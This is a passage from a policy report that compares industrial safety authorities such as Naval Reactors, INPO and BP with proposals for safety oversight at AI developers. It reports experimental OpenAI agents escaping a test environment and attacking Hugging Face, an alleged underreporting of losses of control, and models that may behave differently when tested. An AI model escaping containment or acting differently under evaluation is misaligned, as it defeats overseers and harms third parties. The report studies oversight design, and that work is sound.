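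INPO cannot fine a company or shut down a reactor. In its early years it mostly relied on persuasion, and some managers ignored it. Its second leader, Zack Pate, who had also served under Rickover, relied more on embarrassment. INPO gives each plant a grade from 1 to 5, and Pate showed the grades to the assembled chief executives at a private annual meeting. An executive whose plant had a bad grade sat among colleagues who knew that he was endangering their business. The industry's mutual insurer also requires its members to belong to INPO and considers the grades when it sets premiums.

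Peach Bottom, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, showed the limits of peer pressure. INPO had criticized its management for years with little effect. In March 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission ordered the plant to shut down because operators had been sleeping in the control room. INPO's criticism carried real weight only after that order. Pate wrote to the owner's board of directors that the company needed fundamental changes, and its top executives left in 1988. Rees concluded that INPO depended on the commission. Companies listened to INPO partly because the commission, which had legal powers, might step in next.

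American nuclear plants have improved since the early 1980s. James Ellis, the retired admiral who headed INPO in 2010, said that a typical reactor had about seven automatic shutdowns a year in the early 1980s and almost none by 2010. Reactors produced about 56 percent of their maximum possible output in 1980 and have produced around 90 percent or more since the early 2000s. Frequent shutdowns test the safety systems and usually mean that something is wrong with the equipment or the people, though a plant that runs steadily isn't necessarily safe.

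It is much less clear how much of this improvement INPO caused. After Three Mile Island, the commission imposed hundreds of new requirements, operators gained experience, and the weakest plants closed. When many states opened their electricity markets to competition in the late 1990s, an idle reactor became more expensive for its owner. The economist Catherine Hausman found in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (2014) that safety did not get worse at plants that utilities sold to independent power companies, and by some measures it improved. The profit motive may therefore explain some of the later gains.

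INPO also missed the hole in the reactor lid at Davis-Besse, the worst American case since 1979. It had evaluated the plant repeatedly while acid was eating away the steel. INPO keeps its evaluations and grades confidential, so researchers can't compare a plant's grades with what later happened there, and outsiders can't easily check how often INPO misses problems. Its defenders argue that plants would be less frank if their reports became public, which is probably true.

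Like Naval Reactors, INPO has expertise, shared incident reports, demanding inspections and long-serving staff, but it cannot approve designs or refuse departures from them. No statute created it, yet it has lasted for 47 years. Its members could abolish it, but they would lose their insurance arrangements and draw the regulator's attention.

### BP's safety function after Deepwater Horizon

BP is the closest example of a private company building a strong technical authority for itself. It had already had help from Admiral Bowman, a former director of Naval Reactors. After an explosion at its Texas City refinery killed 15 people in 2005, BP set up an outside panel under former Secretary of State James Baker. Bowman and Nancy Leveson, a critic of high-reliability theory, were members. In January 2007 the panel found that BP had paid too little attention to preventing fires and explosions,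 as opposed to ordinary injuries, at its American refineries. Among other things, it recommended a monitor who would report to BP's board for at least five years.

BP appointed the monitor, but the panel had examined only its refineries. On April 20, 2010, gas from BP's Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico exploded aboard the drilling rig Deepwater Horizon. Eleven workers died, and oil flowed into the Gulf for 87 days. The sociologist Andrew Hopkins argued in *Disastrous Decisions* (2012) that BP's decentralized structure had left engineers too dependent on local managers, who were under pressure to drill quickly and cheaply.

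In September 2010 BP's incoming chief executive, Bob Dudley, announced a new safety and operational risk function. He chose Mark Bly, who had led BP's internal investigation of the accident, to run it and report directly to him. The function set company-wide standards and audited whether each business met them. It also placed specialists in the operating businesses, much as Rickover had placed representatives in shipyards, and these specialists reported to Bly rather than to the local manager. The function had authority to intervene in any of BP's technical activities.

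BP made a serious attempt at separate technical authority. The specialists were close enough to the work to understand it, and they reported to managers whose success did not depend on the next well. But BP could not protect the function from the company itself. The chief executive had created it and could dissolve it, and neither Bly nor his successors had a protected term.

For several years, though, outsiders monitored BP. In November 2012 it agreed to plead guilty to criminal charges, including manslaughter, and accepted five years of probation with a monitor for the safety of its deepwater drilling. The government had also barred it from new federal contracts. To lift that ban, BP agreed with the Environmental Protection Agency in March 2014 to five years of independent audits. Under that scrutiny, BP would have had trouble explaining why it was weakening its safety staff.

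The agreement ended in March 2019. In February 2020 a new chief executive, Bernard Looney, announced a reorganization of the whole company. The executive team he chose had no separate head of safety and operational risk. BP continued the work, much of it in the division responsible for production and operations. The separate position on the executive team had lasted about as long as the outside supervision. The timing may be a coincidence, since Looney was changing almost everything and his main concern was BP's move away from oil.

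By BP's own count, its most serious leaks and other losses of containment fell from 74 in 2011 to 20 in 2013. But BP also sold a large part of its business in those years, including the Texas City refinery, so it had fewer places where leaks could happen. In September 2022 a fire at its refinery near Toledo, Ohio, killed two workers. A single fire can't show that the reorganization made BP less safe, especially since 15 people died at Texas City and 11 at Macondo under two earlier structures.

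The wider oil industry tried to copy INPO as well. The presidential commission on the spill recommended an industry safety institute on that model, and warned that the American Petroleum Institute should not run it because the API also lobbies for oil companies. In 2011 the industry set up its Center for Offshore Safety inside the API. Oil companies also have less reason than nuclear companies to help each other, because they compete for the same fields and guard their technology. The electric utilities of 1979 were mostly regional monopolies and had little reason to keep secrets from one another.

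### The Energy Department's weapons sites

The Department of Energy could have copied Naval Reactors most easily, because half of the program was already part of the department. In May 2004 the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, citing Columbia and Davis-Besse, urged the department not to hand more safety decisions to its field offices until it had stronger technical oversight at headquarters. The department accepted the advice and created "central technical authorities", senior officials responsible for nuclear safety requirements and exemptions from them, each with a small expert staff.

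The posts went to officials in the ordinary line of management. This arrangement was closer to integrated authority than to SUBSAFE, but it lacked the conditions that make integrated authority work at Naval Reactors. The officials did not need to have spent a career on the technology, and they were usually replaced when the administration changed.

Serious lapses continued. In 2013 Los Alamos National Laboratory stopped most work in its plutonium facility because of weaknesses in its precautions against accidental chain reactions, after many of the specialists had left. In February 2014 a drum of waste from Los Alamos burst in an underground repository in New Mexico. Workers had packed it with a wheat-based cat litter instead of the clay kind, and the litter reacted with chemicals in the waste. About 20 workers received small doses of radiation, and the repository closed for almost three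 years. A technical authority is supposed to catch small departures from requirements like the change of litter. The safety board could not have forbidden the change, because Congress had given it the power to make recommendations but not to issue orders.

### What the copies have in common

The table treats NASA's two versions of technical authority as separate cases because different Administrators designed them.

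| Case | What it copied | What it left out | Who could undo it | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NASA's warrant holders, from 2004 | Control of requirements and waivers, separate funding | A large permanent staff, a protected term | The Administrator | Replaced within about two years |
| NASA's center-based authority, from 2006 | Separate chains of command, recorded dissent | Deep knowledge of contractors' designs, a protected term | The Administrator | Still in place, but did not prevent the Starliner failures |
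| Three Mile Island's operators, 1979 | Navy-trained people | The designers and rules that went with Navy plants | The owner | A partial meltdown |
| INPO, from 1979 | Expert inspection, shared incident reports, Navy veterans | Power to approve or refuse designs | Its member companies, at a high cost | Still operating; plants improved, but it missed Davis-Besse |
| BP's safety function, from 2010 | Power to intervene, specialists on site, a direct line to the chief executive | A protected term, a legal basis of its own | The chief executive | Lost its separate place on the executive team in 2020 |
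| Weapons sites, from 2005 | Named officials responsible for safety requirements | Long tenure, required technical experience | The department | Serious lapses in 2013 and 2014 |

These six cases cannot show how much any one feature reduces accidents, because the organizations had different technologies, budgets and starting points. Most of them also reformed just after a disaster. An organization will probably do better in the few years after its worst one whatever it changes, because accidents are partly bad luck and people are more careful after a disaster. The table also includes only cases that people wrote about. It would probably leave out a company that copied Rickover's methods and had no accidents, or one that dropped them within a year.

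A single case can still disprove a sweeping claim. Three Mile Island shows that Navy training is not enough to keep a reactor safe, and Starliner shows that a separate chain of command is not enough to ensure safety. INPO shows that a safety organization can last without its own statute, but not that it can last without some outside force behind it.

The cases are better evidence about whether a safety authority lasts than about whether it improves safety, because reorganizations are easier to trace than accidents that didn't happen. At NASA and BP, the person at the top could redesign the safety authority alone, and a later leader did so. Abolishing INPO would have badly hurt its members, and they have kept it. This pattern is a reasonable guess about what makes such an authority last, but not an established finding, because it rests on three organizations and INPO differs from the other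 two in many other ways.

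## What could anchor a safety authority inside an AI developer

The head of an AI developer can normally reorganize a safety team at will, as leaders did at NASA and BP. To prevent this, the team needs a government anchor, meaning a law or official agreement that the developer cannot change alone. Naval Reactors has had one since Congress wrote the 1982 order into law.

Several agreements, laws and proposals might anchor a safety authority inside an AI developer. Five questions help compare them: who can change the arrangement, who can remove the person in charge of safety, whom that person can reach directly, who controls the budget, and what happens if the company refuses to comply. For Naval Reactors, Congress controls both the arrangement and the budget, and the Director has direct access to the two Secretaries, who must both agree to any removal. The order does not specify what happens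 after a refusal to comply.

### OpenAI's agreements with two states

OpenAI began as a nonprofit, so when it wanted to turn its business into a for-profit company in 2025, it needed the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities, not to object. Both set conditions, and California's are in its Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025).

The memorandum leaves the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, in control of the company and places a Safety and Security Committee inside the nonprofit. The committee can demand safeguards and can halt a release even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. A contract between the nonprofit and the company must give the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. On those matters, the company's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, not the financial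 interests of shareholders. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition that criticized the restructuring, considers this rule the most important concession the two states won.

On paper this is technical authority, and it counts as a government anchor because the memorandum ends only if both parties agree in writing, so OpenAI cannot withdraw alone. Its weak point is a sentence that says the committee "will continue to have" the power to halt releases, but then requires only advance notice to the attorney general of material changes to the committee's authority. OpenAI could argue that this lets it narrow the committee's powers after giving notice. Delaware's terms also rely on notice of significant changes in corporate governance, according to Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

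The committee's members are less secure than the committee itself. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, is not allowed to sit on the company's board, but the memorandum has no rule about removing him. Presumably the nonprofit's board can remove him. Nine of that board's 11 directors, including the chief executive, Sam Altman, also sit on the company's board, according to *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review by campaigners.

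The other director who serves only the nonprofit is Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher. He joined in September 2026, about six weeks before OpenAI's deadline for filling such a seat. Christiano (2026) wrote in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. That is unusually candid for a new director, but he and Kolter have only two of the 11 votes.

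Kolter has good access inside OpenAI, where he can attend every meeting of the company's board and receives the same information as its directors. But the regular meetings with the attorney general that the memorandum sets up are for a different nonprofit committee and the company's senior staff.

The budget terms require the company to give the nonprofit the staff and resources it reasonably needs, free of charge, and the nonprofit's board settles any dispute over what is reasonable. Yet in September 2026 Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the part-time directors on the committee had any staff of their own for overseeing the company. The memorandum also does nothing for the employees whose work the committee relies on. *OpenAI Report Card* counts four safety teams that OpenAI has dissolved in about two years, most recently the one that tested models for dangerous abilities.

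Some evidence suggests that the committee's power works. Kolter testified in 2026, in the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman, that the committee had formally requested delays to models twice and met no resistance. In the testimony that Not For Private Gain quotes, he didn't explain what prompted the requests.

It is much less clear what would happen if OpenAI refused to comply. Disputes go to the San Francisco Superior Court, but the memorandum sets no penalty. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the nonprofit and the company in that court on November 16, 2026, after experimental OpenAI agents escaped a test environment in July and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. He sued under unfair competition and public nuisance laws that apply to businesses generally, so he didn't need the memorandum.

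The case also suggests that the memorandum's promise of "timely information" had little effect. Bonta had to use a subpoena, and the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses OpenAI of withholding details even then. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the state alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times in testing, but had disclosed only 27 incidents publicly. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI lab has identified, as Boone (2026) reported in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*.

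The fines Bonta wants, $2,500 per violation, would hardly affect OpenAI unless the court counted a huge number of violations. Court orders could matter more. BP's separate safety function kept its position for about as long as outsiders monitored the company, and a judgment or settlement could place an outside monitor at OpenAI too.

### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, set up its anchor by private arrangement. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust is a small group of trustees who have no financial interest in the company and elect some of its directors. In Anthropic's original 2023 description, the trustees serve one-year terms and choose their own successors, so the chief executive can't replace them.

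The terms became more important on October 26, 2026, when Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) to sell shares to the public. It plans five classes of common stock and is selling only one, according to *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026). *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) explains that the seven founders would hold 50.1 percent of the votes on general matters through a single special share, while the Trust would elect most of the board.

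Mowshowitz (2026) concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust, and that the Trust gains control only when enough founders have left. This does little harm as long as the founders care about safety as much as they say they do. But if they changed their minds and the employees agreed with them, the trustees could not stop them.

The Trust also influences technical decisions only indirectly, because it chooses directors but doesn't approve or refuse models. Mowshowitz describes it as a body for good governance rather than AI safety. A safety officer at Anthropic would depend on the trustees having elected directors willing to back a refusal.

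The Trust agreement differs from OpenAI's arrangement mainly in that no state official has signed it. According to the 2023 description, the company and large, long-standing groups of shareholders can enforce it, but the public cannot. Going public will help somewhat, because securities law punishes companies that mislead investors about who controls them. It will also bring new pressure. According to the Irish Times' *After Anthropic's public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?* (2026), Anthropic is expected to spend its first years on the stock market asking investors for patience while it burns billions of dollars.

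### State and European rules

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026, requires the largest AI developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and report serious incidents to the state. *Trust but Verify* (Singer et al., 2026) describes the idea as trusting companies to design their own precautions while giving public bodies the means to check them.

No company can repeal SB 53, but each company writes the framework that the law requires it to follow. Under OpenAI's voluntary 2025 framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group determines whether a model has crossed a danger threshold and whether the safeguards are good enough. In May 2026, OpenAI published a second, narrower framework to satisfy SB 53 and the European rules, and it risks penalties under SB 53 if it breaks that one. Not For Private Gain found that the second framework leaves out the advisory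 group's responsibility for those judgments, so the group's authority appears only in the voluntary one.

Other companies' frameworks raise the same issue. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) graded 12 of them on 65 criteria, partly because lawmakers were starting to base reporting requirements on these documents even though it was unclear what they committed companies to do.

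For an individual safety officer, the most useful part of SB 53 is its ban on retaliation. Employees who assess or manage the gravest risks can report a catastrophic danger to the attorney general or to federal authorities, and they can sue if the company punishes them for it. Large developers must also run an anonymous reporting channel and brief their directors on it at least every quarter. The law protects someone who reports a danger, but not someone who refuses to approve a model and tells nobody outside the company. The company can still close the whole team and give a commercial reason. The law caps penalties at $1 million per violation and gives the state no power to block a model.

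New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, is due to take effect on January 1, 2027. It closely follows SB 53 but allows fines of up to $3 million for repeat violations and sets up an oversight office inside the state's financial regulator. Illinois has a similar framework. Congress could override all three, so a weak federal law might leave safety staff with less protection than they have now.

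The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI goes further into a company's internal organization. Its safety and security chapter requires companies that sign to assign clear responsibility for managing serious risks. Their boards must ensure that the people responsible have enough staff, money, information and computing power. No American rule on this list addresses the safety budget as directly.

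The code is voluntary, so a company can leave it and try to prove in some other way that it complies with the EU's binding AI Act. Under the Act's timetable, the European Commission gained the power in August 2026 to fine developers of these models up to 3 percent of their worldwide revenue, and it can order a company to withdraw a model from the European market. These penalties are far heavier than California's. A company could still dismiss a stubborn safety chief without breaking the code if it appointed a qualified replacement with adequate resources. It would have more trouble defending a safety chief in name only, because the code includes an instruction to interpret its commitments by their purpose. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* makes this point about incident reports.

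### Borrowing from independent agencies

None of these rules protects a safety officer from dismissal the way the order protects the Director of Naval Reactors. *What AI Labs Can Learn From Independent Agencies About Self-Regulation* (Caputo, 2024) proposed that AI developers add this protection themselves.

He takes agencies such as the Federal Reserve as his model. Its governors serve staggered 14-year terms, the President can remove them only for cause, and the Fed funds itself from interest on its securities. At OpenAI in 2024, management chose the members of the Safety Advisory Group, who rotated every year and had no protection from removal. The board depended on that group to learn whether a model was dangerous. The chief executive therefore controlled the people who were supposed to inform the board about the chief executive's decisions.

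Caputo wanted the board to ratify appointments to the group and its supporting team, and wanted members to be protected from removal. He also proposed a reserve fund to pay for their work whether or not the company was growing, so that opposing the chief executive wouldn't put their salaries at risk.

Courts have become hostile to protections like these for federal officials, as Caputo acknowledged. The legal objection is that the protections interfere with the President's constitutional power over the executive branch. This matters less for an AI developer, because a company's chief executive has no such power and its board is free to limit what the chief executive may do.

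A bigger problem is that a promise in an employment contract is hard to enforce. American courts seldom force an employer to keep someone in a job. They usually award money instead, which a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars could pay. Writing the rule into the company's certificate of incorporation would be stronger, since shareholders normally have to approve changes to the certificate. Not For Private Gain reported that OpenAI has already done this with the rule that directors consider only the mission.

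Even then, the protection depends on how strong the board is. OpenAI's directors dismissed Altman in November 2023, but within days he had returned and most of them were leaving the board. They had the formal power to remove him, but no outside official was committed to supporting them. Caputo accepted that his internal protections might not be enough and that outside regulation would still be necessary.

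### Evaluators on the premises

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants outsiders to work inside AI developers. In October 2026 Anthropic began giving METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, roughly the access an employee has. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) sets out a test of independence, under which evaluators should not own shares in the company or depend on it financially.

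Six METR researchers have company laptops and office space at Anthropic. Anthropic cannot veto what they publish. It can require them to remove a few kinds of information, such as customer data, but METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified. Dmytro Syzov (2026), who described these terms on the Ukrainian site InternetUA, wrote that Anthropic compares the arrangement to regulators placing examiners in large banks.

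A bank cannot send its examiners away, but Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR's staff have. Gyges also argued that METR has too few people and that they are too close to the company. METR had already disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research center with some of them.

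Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues for evaluators on site. Outsiders who test only a finished model would have missed the Hugging Face attack, which came from models still in development. This is a good argument for access, although Apollo is itself working toward becoming an embedded evaluator. It doesn't address the complaints that the evaluators are too close to the company and that the company can end the arrangement. If Anthropic expelled METR, the researchers could tell the public, which would embarrass Anthropic but not restore their access.

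Evaluators also have no settled system of funding and no standards yet for their access or reports, as Anthropic concedes in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture, another of its evaluators, each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. Even a well-funded evaluator with full access can only report a problem, and METR has no power to refuse a model.

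### Proposals for a federal law

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposed making such evaluators part of federal law. His other four principles are risk assessments, testing and auditing, a limit on how fast AI systems can improve themselves, and government control over the pace of the most advanced development. According to *Dario Amodei outlines AI policy suggestions, Anthropic's internal safety efforts* (Deutscher, 2026), the auditor could be a federal agency or a government-licensed private organization, and the government could block models that become more capable without becoming safer.

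A law would address Gyges' point about revocation, since a company could not end access that Congress required. But it would not automatically remove the dependence on the company. If companies could choose and pay their own licensed auditors, the auditors would have a reason to keep them happy.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objected to an earlier version of the plan because it came from the company winning the race, and doubted that the industry should police itself. In the November essay, Amodei partly answers this objection by asking for legislation. According to passages quoted in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he also wants states to remain free to pass stronger laws in most areas, and does not want compliance to protect companies from lawsuits. An industry trying to write itself an easy law would probably want the opposite on both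 points, but a company can still shape the details of a law it helped to propose.

Companies' most common objection to regulation has been that it would slow them down. Caputo agreed that protected safety staff would cause friction and use resources that could have gone into useful products. The objection is weaker now that the head of a leading developer argues that the industry has to slow down anyway. According to Mowshowitz's summary, Amodei responds to worries about China by saying that the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions.

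A law written to limit the delay can be easy to evade. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examined a framework that would require the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a small federal office, to evaluate models before release. The office could not block a release, and if it missed its deadline, the developer could go ahead. The strength of the requirement would therefore depend on the office's staffing. The institute suggested that because there are only about five leading developers, government assessors might be faster and more independent than a new industry of private ones.

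Congress has not passed any of this. In July 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act, which has four other sponsors from both parties and grew out of a 269-page draft (*Congress moves at tech pace*). An older Senate bill from Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would require developers to give a new Department of Energy program information about their systems before deploying them. MIRI welcomed that bill as a foundation for stronger oversight in *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025).

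Both bills will lapse when this Congress ends in early January unless it passes them first. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that federal legislation had largely stalled by the end of November, but that the Democrats who take control in January are more interested in it. They may still face resistance from President Trump, whose administration has preferred what *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* (Duball) calls a self-regulatory framework. Anthropic and other companies have signed a White House accord that includes a pledge to work with independent evaluators, but that pledge does not anchor a safety authority in government.

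### How close these come to a statute

| Arrangement | Who can change it | Who can remove the person in charge of safety | Direct access | Budget | If the company refuses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's memorandum with California | OpenAI and the attorney general together, though some changes need only notice | Probably the nonprofit's board | The company's board | The company pays, and the nonprofit's board settles disputes | The attorney general can go to court |
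| Anthropic's Trust | Founders and employees together | Trustees choose their own successors | The directors they elect | No known guarantee | The company or large shareholders can sue |
| SB 53 | California's legislature, or Congress | The company, but not as retaliation for reporting | State and federal authorities | The company | Fines of up to $1 million per violation |
| RAISE Act, from 2027 | New York's legislature, or Congress | The company, within general employment law | State officials, under general whistleblower law | The company | Fines of up to $3 million |
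| EU code of practice | EU officials, but a company can leave | The company | The company's board | The company, which promises adequate resources | Heavy fines or withdrawal of a model, under the AI Act |
| Caputo's proposal | The company | The board, under restrictions | The board | A reserve fund | No outside remedy |
| Amodei's proposal | Congress | Not among its five principles | Not among its five principles | Not settled | The government could block a model |

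OpenAI's memorandum comes closest to the law behind Naval Reactors, because it names a safety body, gives it the power to refuse, and requires an outsider's consent to end the agreement. It is still much weaker, because a single attorney general could agree to end it, whereas changing the status of Naval Reactors takes an act of Congress. It would also be hard to repeat at other companies. California and Delaware had leverage because OpenAI was a charity that wanted to restructure, and Anthropic and Google never needed that kind of permission.

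Companies cannot change the state and European laws, but those laws mostly regulate what a developer publishes and how it manages risk. A developer can still replace a safety officer who keeps refusing. A federal statute could protect such officers at every developer, but none of Amodei's five principles is about who may dismiss a company's safety staff.

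## Which features could transfer to AI developers

Legal protection is only one feature of Naval Reactors, and several of the others require no law. An AI developer could start requiring written dissents next week, but it could not give its technical head a second employer or find a customer that has no other supplier.

Rickover warned against picking out one element of his program, but every organization that borrowed from it has done so. Whether a borrowed feature works depends largely on whether the borrower also has the conditions that supported it at Naval Reactors.

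### Few people have proposed it

Almost nobody has argued in print for giving AI developers something like Naval Reactors. The most direct proposal is War on the Rocks' *Who is the Admiral Rickover of Naval Artificial Intelligence?*, by the naval officers Connor McLemore and Eric Jimenez. They wanted the Navy to put one person in charge of AI for combat systems. That person would answer to the Chief of Naval Operations and control who joined the program and how they trained. They would also get separate powers from the Defense Department's then-new Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, much as Rickover did from the Atomic Energy Commission. But the officers' main complaint was that the Navy was adopting AI too slowly. The second source of authority also proved fragile, because the department folded the center into another office in 2022.

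Others have used Rickover's name for a building program. *Nuclear-powered compute demands one standard, one accountable office and one national mission* (Hermann, 2026) summarizes Mike Hewitt's call for a "Rickover Plan" for AI, meaning national investment in computing, energy and chips. Hewitt runs IP3, a company that promotes nuclear power projects.

Research on high-reliability organizations has had more influence. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) applies lessons from Challenger, Chernobyl and other disasters to the companies that build AI. It finds that the companies' targets reward releases and growth and that their safety reviewers have no veto. Kroll, Smart and colleagues reject talk of catastrophe from AI itself, unlike many people who want stronger safety staff at AI developers. But they recommend much the same organization, with senior safety posts, traceable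 decisions and protected dissent.

*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) draws on the same tradition for a researchers' code of conduct. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) and *Reliable agent engineering should integrate machine-compatible organizational principles* (2025) apply the tradition to AI agents, not to the companies that make them. In *The Six Sigma Agent*, agreement among several model outputs replaces deference to experts. That may make an agent more dependable, but it doesn't determine who can stop a release.

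*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. These works cover the early atomic age, strategic competition, international agreements and, more recently, domestic safety rules. Those on domestic rules draw mainly on the example of regulators of civilian nuclear power, aviation, medicines and finance. Unlike Naval Reactors, which runs its own program, these regulators inspect programs run by others.

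### How models differ from reactors

Naval Reactors can reject a valve because a drawing gives its thickness and engineers know why the thickness matters. No comparable specification covers how an AI model should behave in every situation, so developers rely on tests. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) points out that a model may recognize a test and behave differently in real use. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission expects a reactor's designers to show that a large core melt would happen less than once in 10,000 years. Hastings-Woodhouse thought that a complete argument of this kind was not yet possible for AI models much more advanced than those of 2025.

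Even a model that passes every test can cause an accident. Kroll and colleagues stress that accidents come from the way software, people and incentives interact, which a test of the model alone doesn't measure.

Rickover did not inherit a full set of standards either, and his office worked out many of its requirements as it went along. By 1949, according to Yang, the world had produced only about a shoeboxful of purified zirconium, the metal he wanted for covering the fuel. But before building a core, his engineers could calculate how much heat it would give off after shutdown, while AI developers have no theory that predicts a new model's abilities nearly as well.

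AI developers also compete for customers, which Naval Reactors does not. The Navy has to wait if Naval Reactors delays a submarine, but an AI developer's customers can switch to a rival's model the same day. Rickover was racing the Soviet Union to build a nuclear submarine, but the Soviet navy could not take his customer or hire his engineers.

AI models also change much faster than naval reactors. The Navy used 27 reactor plant designs in about half a century, while a leading AI developer may release several models in a year. If a new model comes out every three months, a six-week review takes up about half the time between releases. Much of what reviewers learn about one model may not apply to the next.

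Heavy use partly makes up for this. If a model has 3 million conversations without one kind of failure, the formula for reactor-years puts the 95 percent upper limit on that failure's rate at about one in a million conversations. A popular model could reach that total within days. The calculation assumes that somebody would notice the failure and that future conversations will resemble past ones, so it is more useful for common mistakes than for a rare act that a model attempts only when it has an unusual opportunity.

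Finally, AI developers have few safe ways to try a model at full scale. In 1953 Rickover tested an exact duplicate of the Nautilus reactor in Idaho, inside a section of submarine hull. According to a column in the National Board Bulletin, he ran it for four days to simulate a voyage to Ireland. Halfway through, the plant was making worrying noises, but he insisted on continuing over his team's objections. An inspection afterwards found that the reactor was sound but the drive train needed work. Idaho National Laboratory explains that the Atomic Energy Commission had chosen a remote site so that isolation and engineered safeguards would together limit the harm from an accident.

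A developer can use a model internally or give it to a small group of customers first. But an isolated test can't reproduce what millions of people will do with a model, including those who want to misuse it, and each added connection to the outside world makes the test less isolated. Isolation can also fail, as it did before the Hugging Face attack. Unlike a shipyard, a developer can withdraw a faulty model from its own servers within minutes, but it loses this advantage if it publishes the model's files for anyone to download.

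### Ten features and what they depend on

| Feature | Condition it depends on | Does an AI developer have it? | Who has to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concurrence with written dissent | A decision-maker who reads objections and can wait | It could | The company |
| Incident reporting | Clear definitions and no penalty for reporting | Partly | The company, plus an outside body to share reports |
| Technical competence | Experts who stay | It has experts, but rivals recruit them | The company |
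| Control over hiring and training | Power over everyone who operates the system | Over staff, not the public | The company |
| Pay without schedule bonuses | A payer that doesn't profit from speed | No, but it can change how it pays reviewers | The company |
| Strict but achievable requirements | Knowledge of what is safe enough | For some hazards | The company, plus an outside body for common rules |
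| Resident representatives | A separate employer with power to stop work | No | An outside party |
| Single accountable head | Power that matches the responsibility | Only in its chief executive | The company to appoint, the law to protect |
| Long tenure | Protection from dismissal and knowledge that stays useful | Neither, for the most part | The law |
| Dual appointment | Two superiors with different interests | Rarely | The law, or an agreement with a government |

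### What a company can adopt alone

Concurrence is probably the easiest feature to copy. A developer could list the teams that must agree to a release, such as those for security, biological risks and model behavior. It would hold the release until each team had agreed or explained in writing why it did not.

Formally inviting dissent is useless if the person in charge has already decided. Kroll and colleagues argue that the outcome depends on whether the organization has agreed beforehand to treat a concern as decisive, so that nobody has to reargue the point each time. They also cite experiments in which assigned devil's advocates had little effect because the other participants saw the dissent as an exercise. A developer would do better to collect objections from people who actually hold them.

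Companies also face a legal risk that Naval Reactors mostly avoids. Its technical files are largely classified, but a plaintiff might obtain an AI developer's written dissents in a lawsuit like California's against OpenAI. The company's lawyers therefore have a reason to discourage employees from writing frankly.

Another option is the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's process for "differing professional opinions", which Hastings-Woodhouse recommends as a model. A three-person panel, ideally from outside the employee's chain of command, reviews the objection, and someone else can present it so that the employee stays anonymous. The seven sailors who kept quiet at Charleston might have used such a process.

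Incident reporting should in some ways be easier for an AI developer than for the Navy. Software can record what a model does, and every copy of the model is the same, so a fault in one copy is a fault in all of them. The developer could adopt the Navy's three grades of incident. An agent's escape from its test environment would be first-order, a failed attempt second-order, and a gap in the monitoring logs third-order. Hatz's review recommends that developers decide in advance which events they must report, which would make it harder to redefine a problem later to avoid reporting it.

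The main obstacle to incident reporting is that a company that counts its incidents carefully can look worse than one that doesn't. OpenAI's alleged admission of more than 80 losses of control is now part of a case against it. An outside body like the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) could collect confidential reports from all developers and share the lessons, but the secrecy would make it hard to evaluate, as it does INPO.

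Developers already employ many of the world's best AI engineers, but engineers can know how to build a model without knowing how it could cause a disaster. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a survey of 111 AI experts in which most had not heard of basic concepts of catastrophic risk. Rickover faced a shortage of specialists and trained his own. Yang writes that each officer and engineer Rickover hired had to submit a study plan, which came to 854 hours in all. From 1950 a school at Oak Ridge also trained about 100 people a year for the Navy, its contractors and the electric utilities. AI developers could set up a similar joint school without any new law.

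Keeping those people would be harder. Engineers who wanted to design submarine reactors had few other places to work, while an AI researcher who loses an argument about a release can join a competitor. Most of the leading American developers are in California, where courts won't enforce most noncompete agreements.

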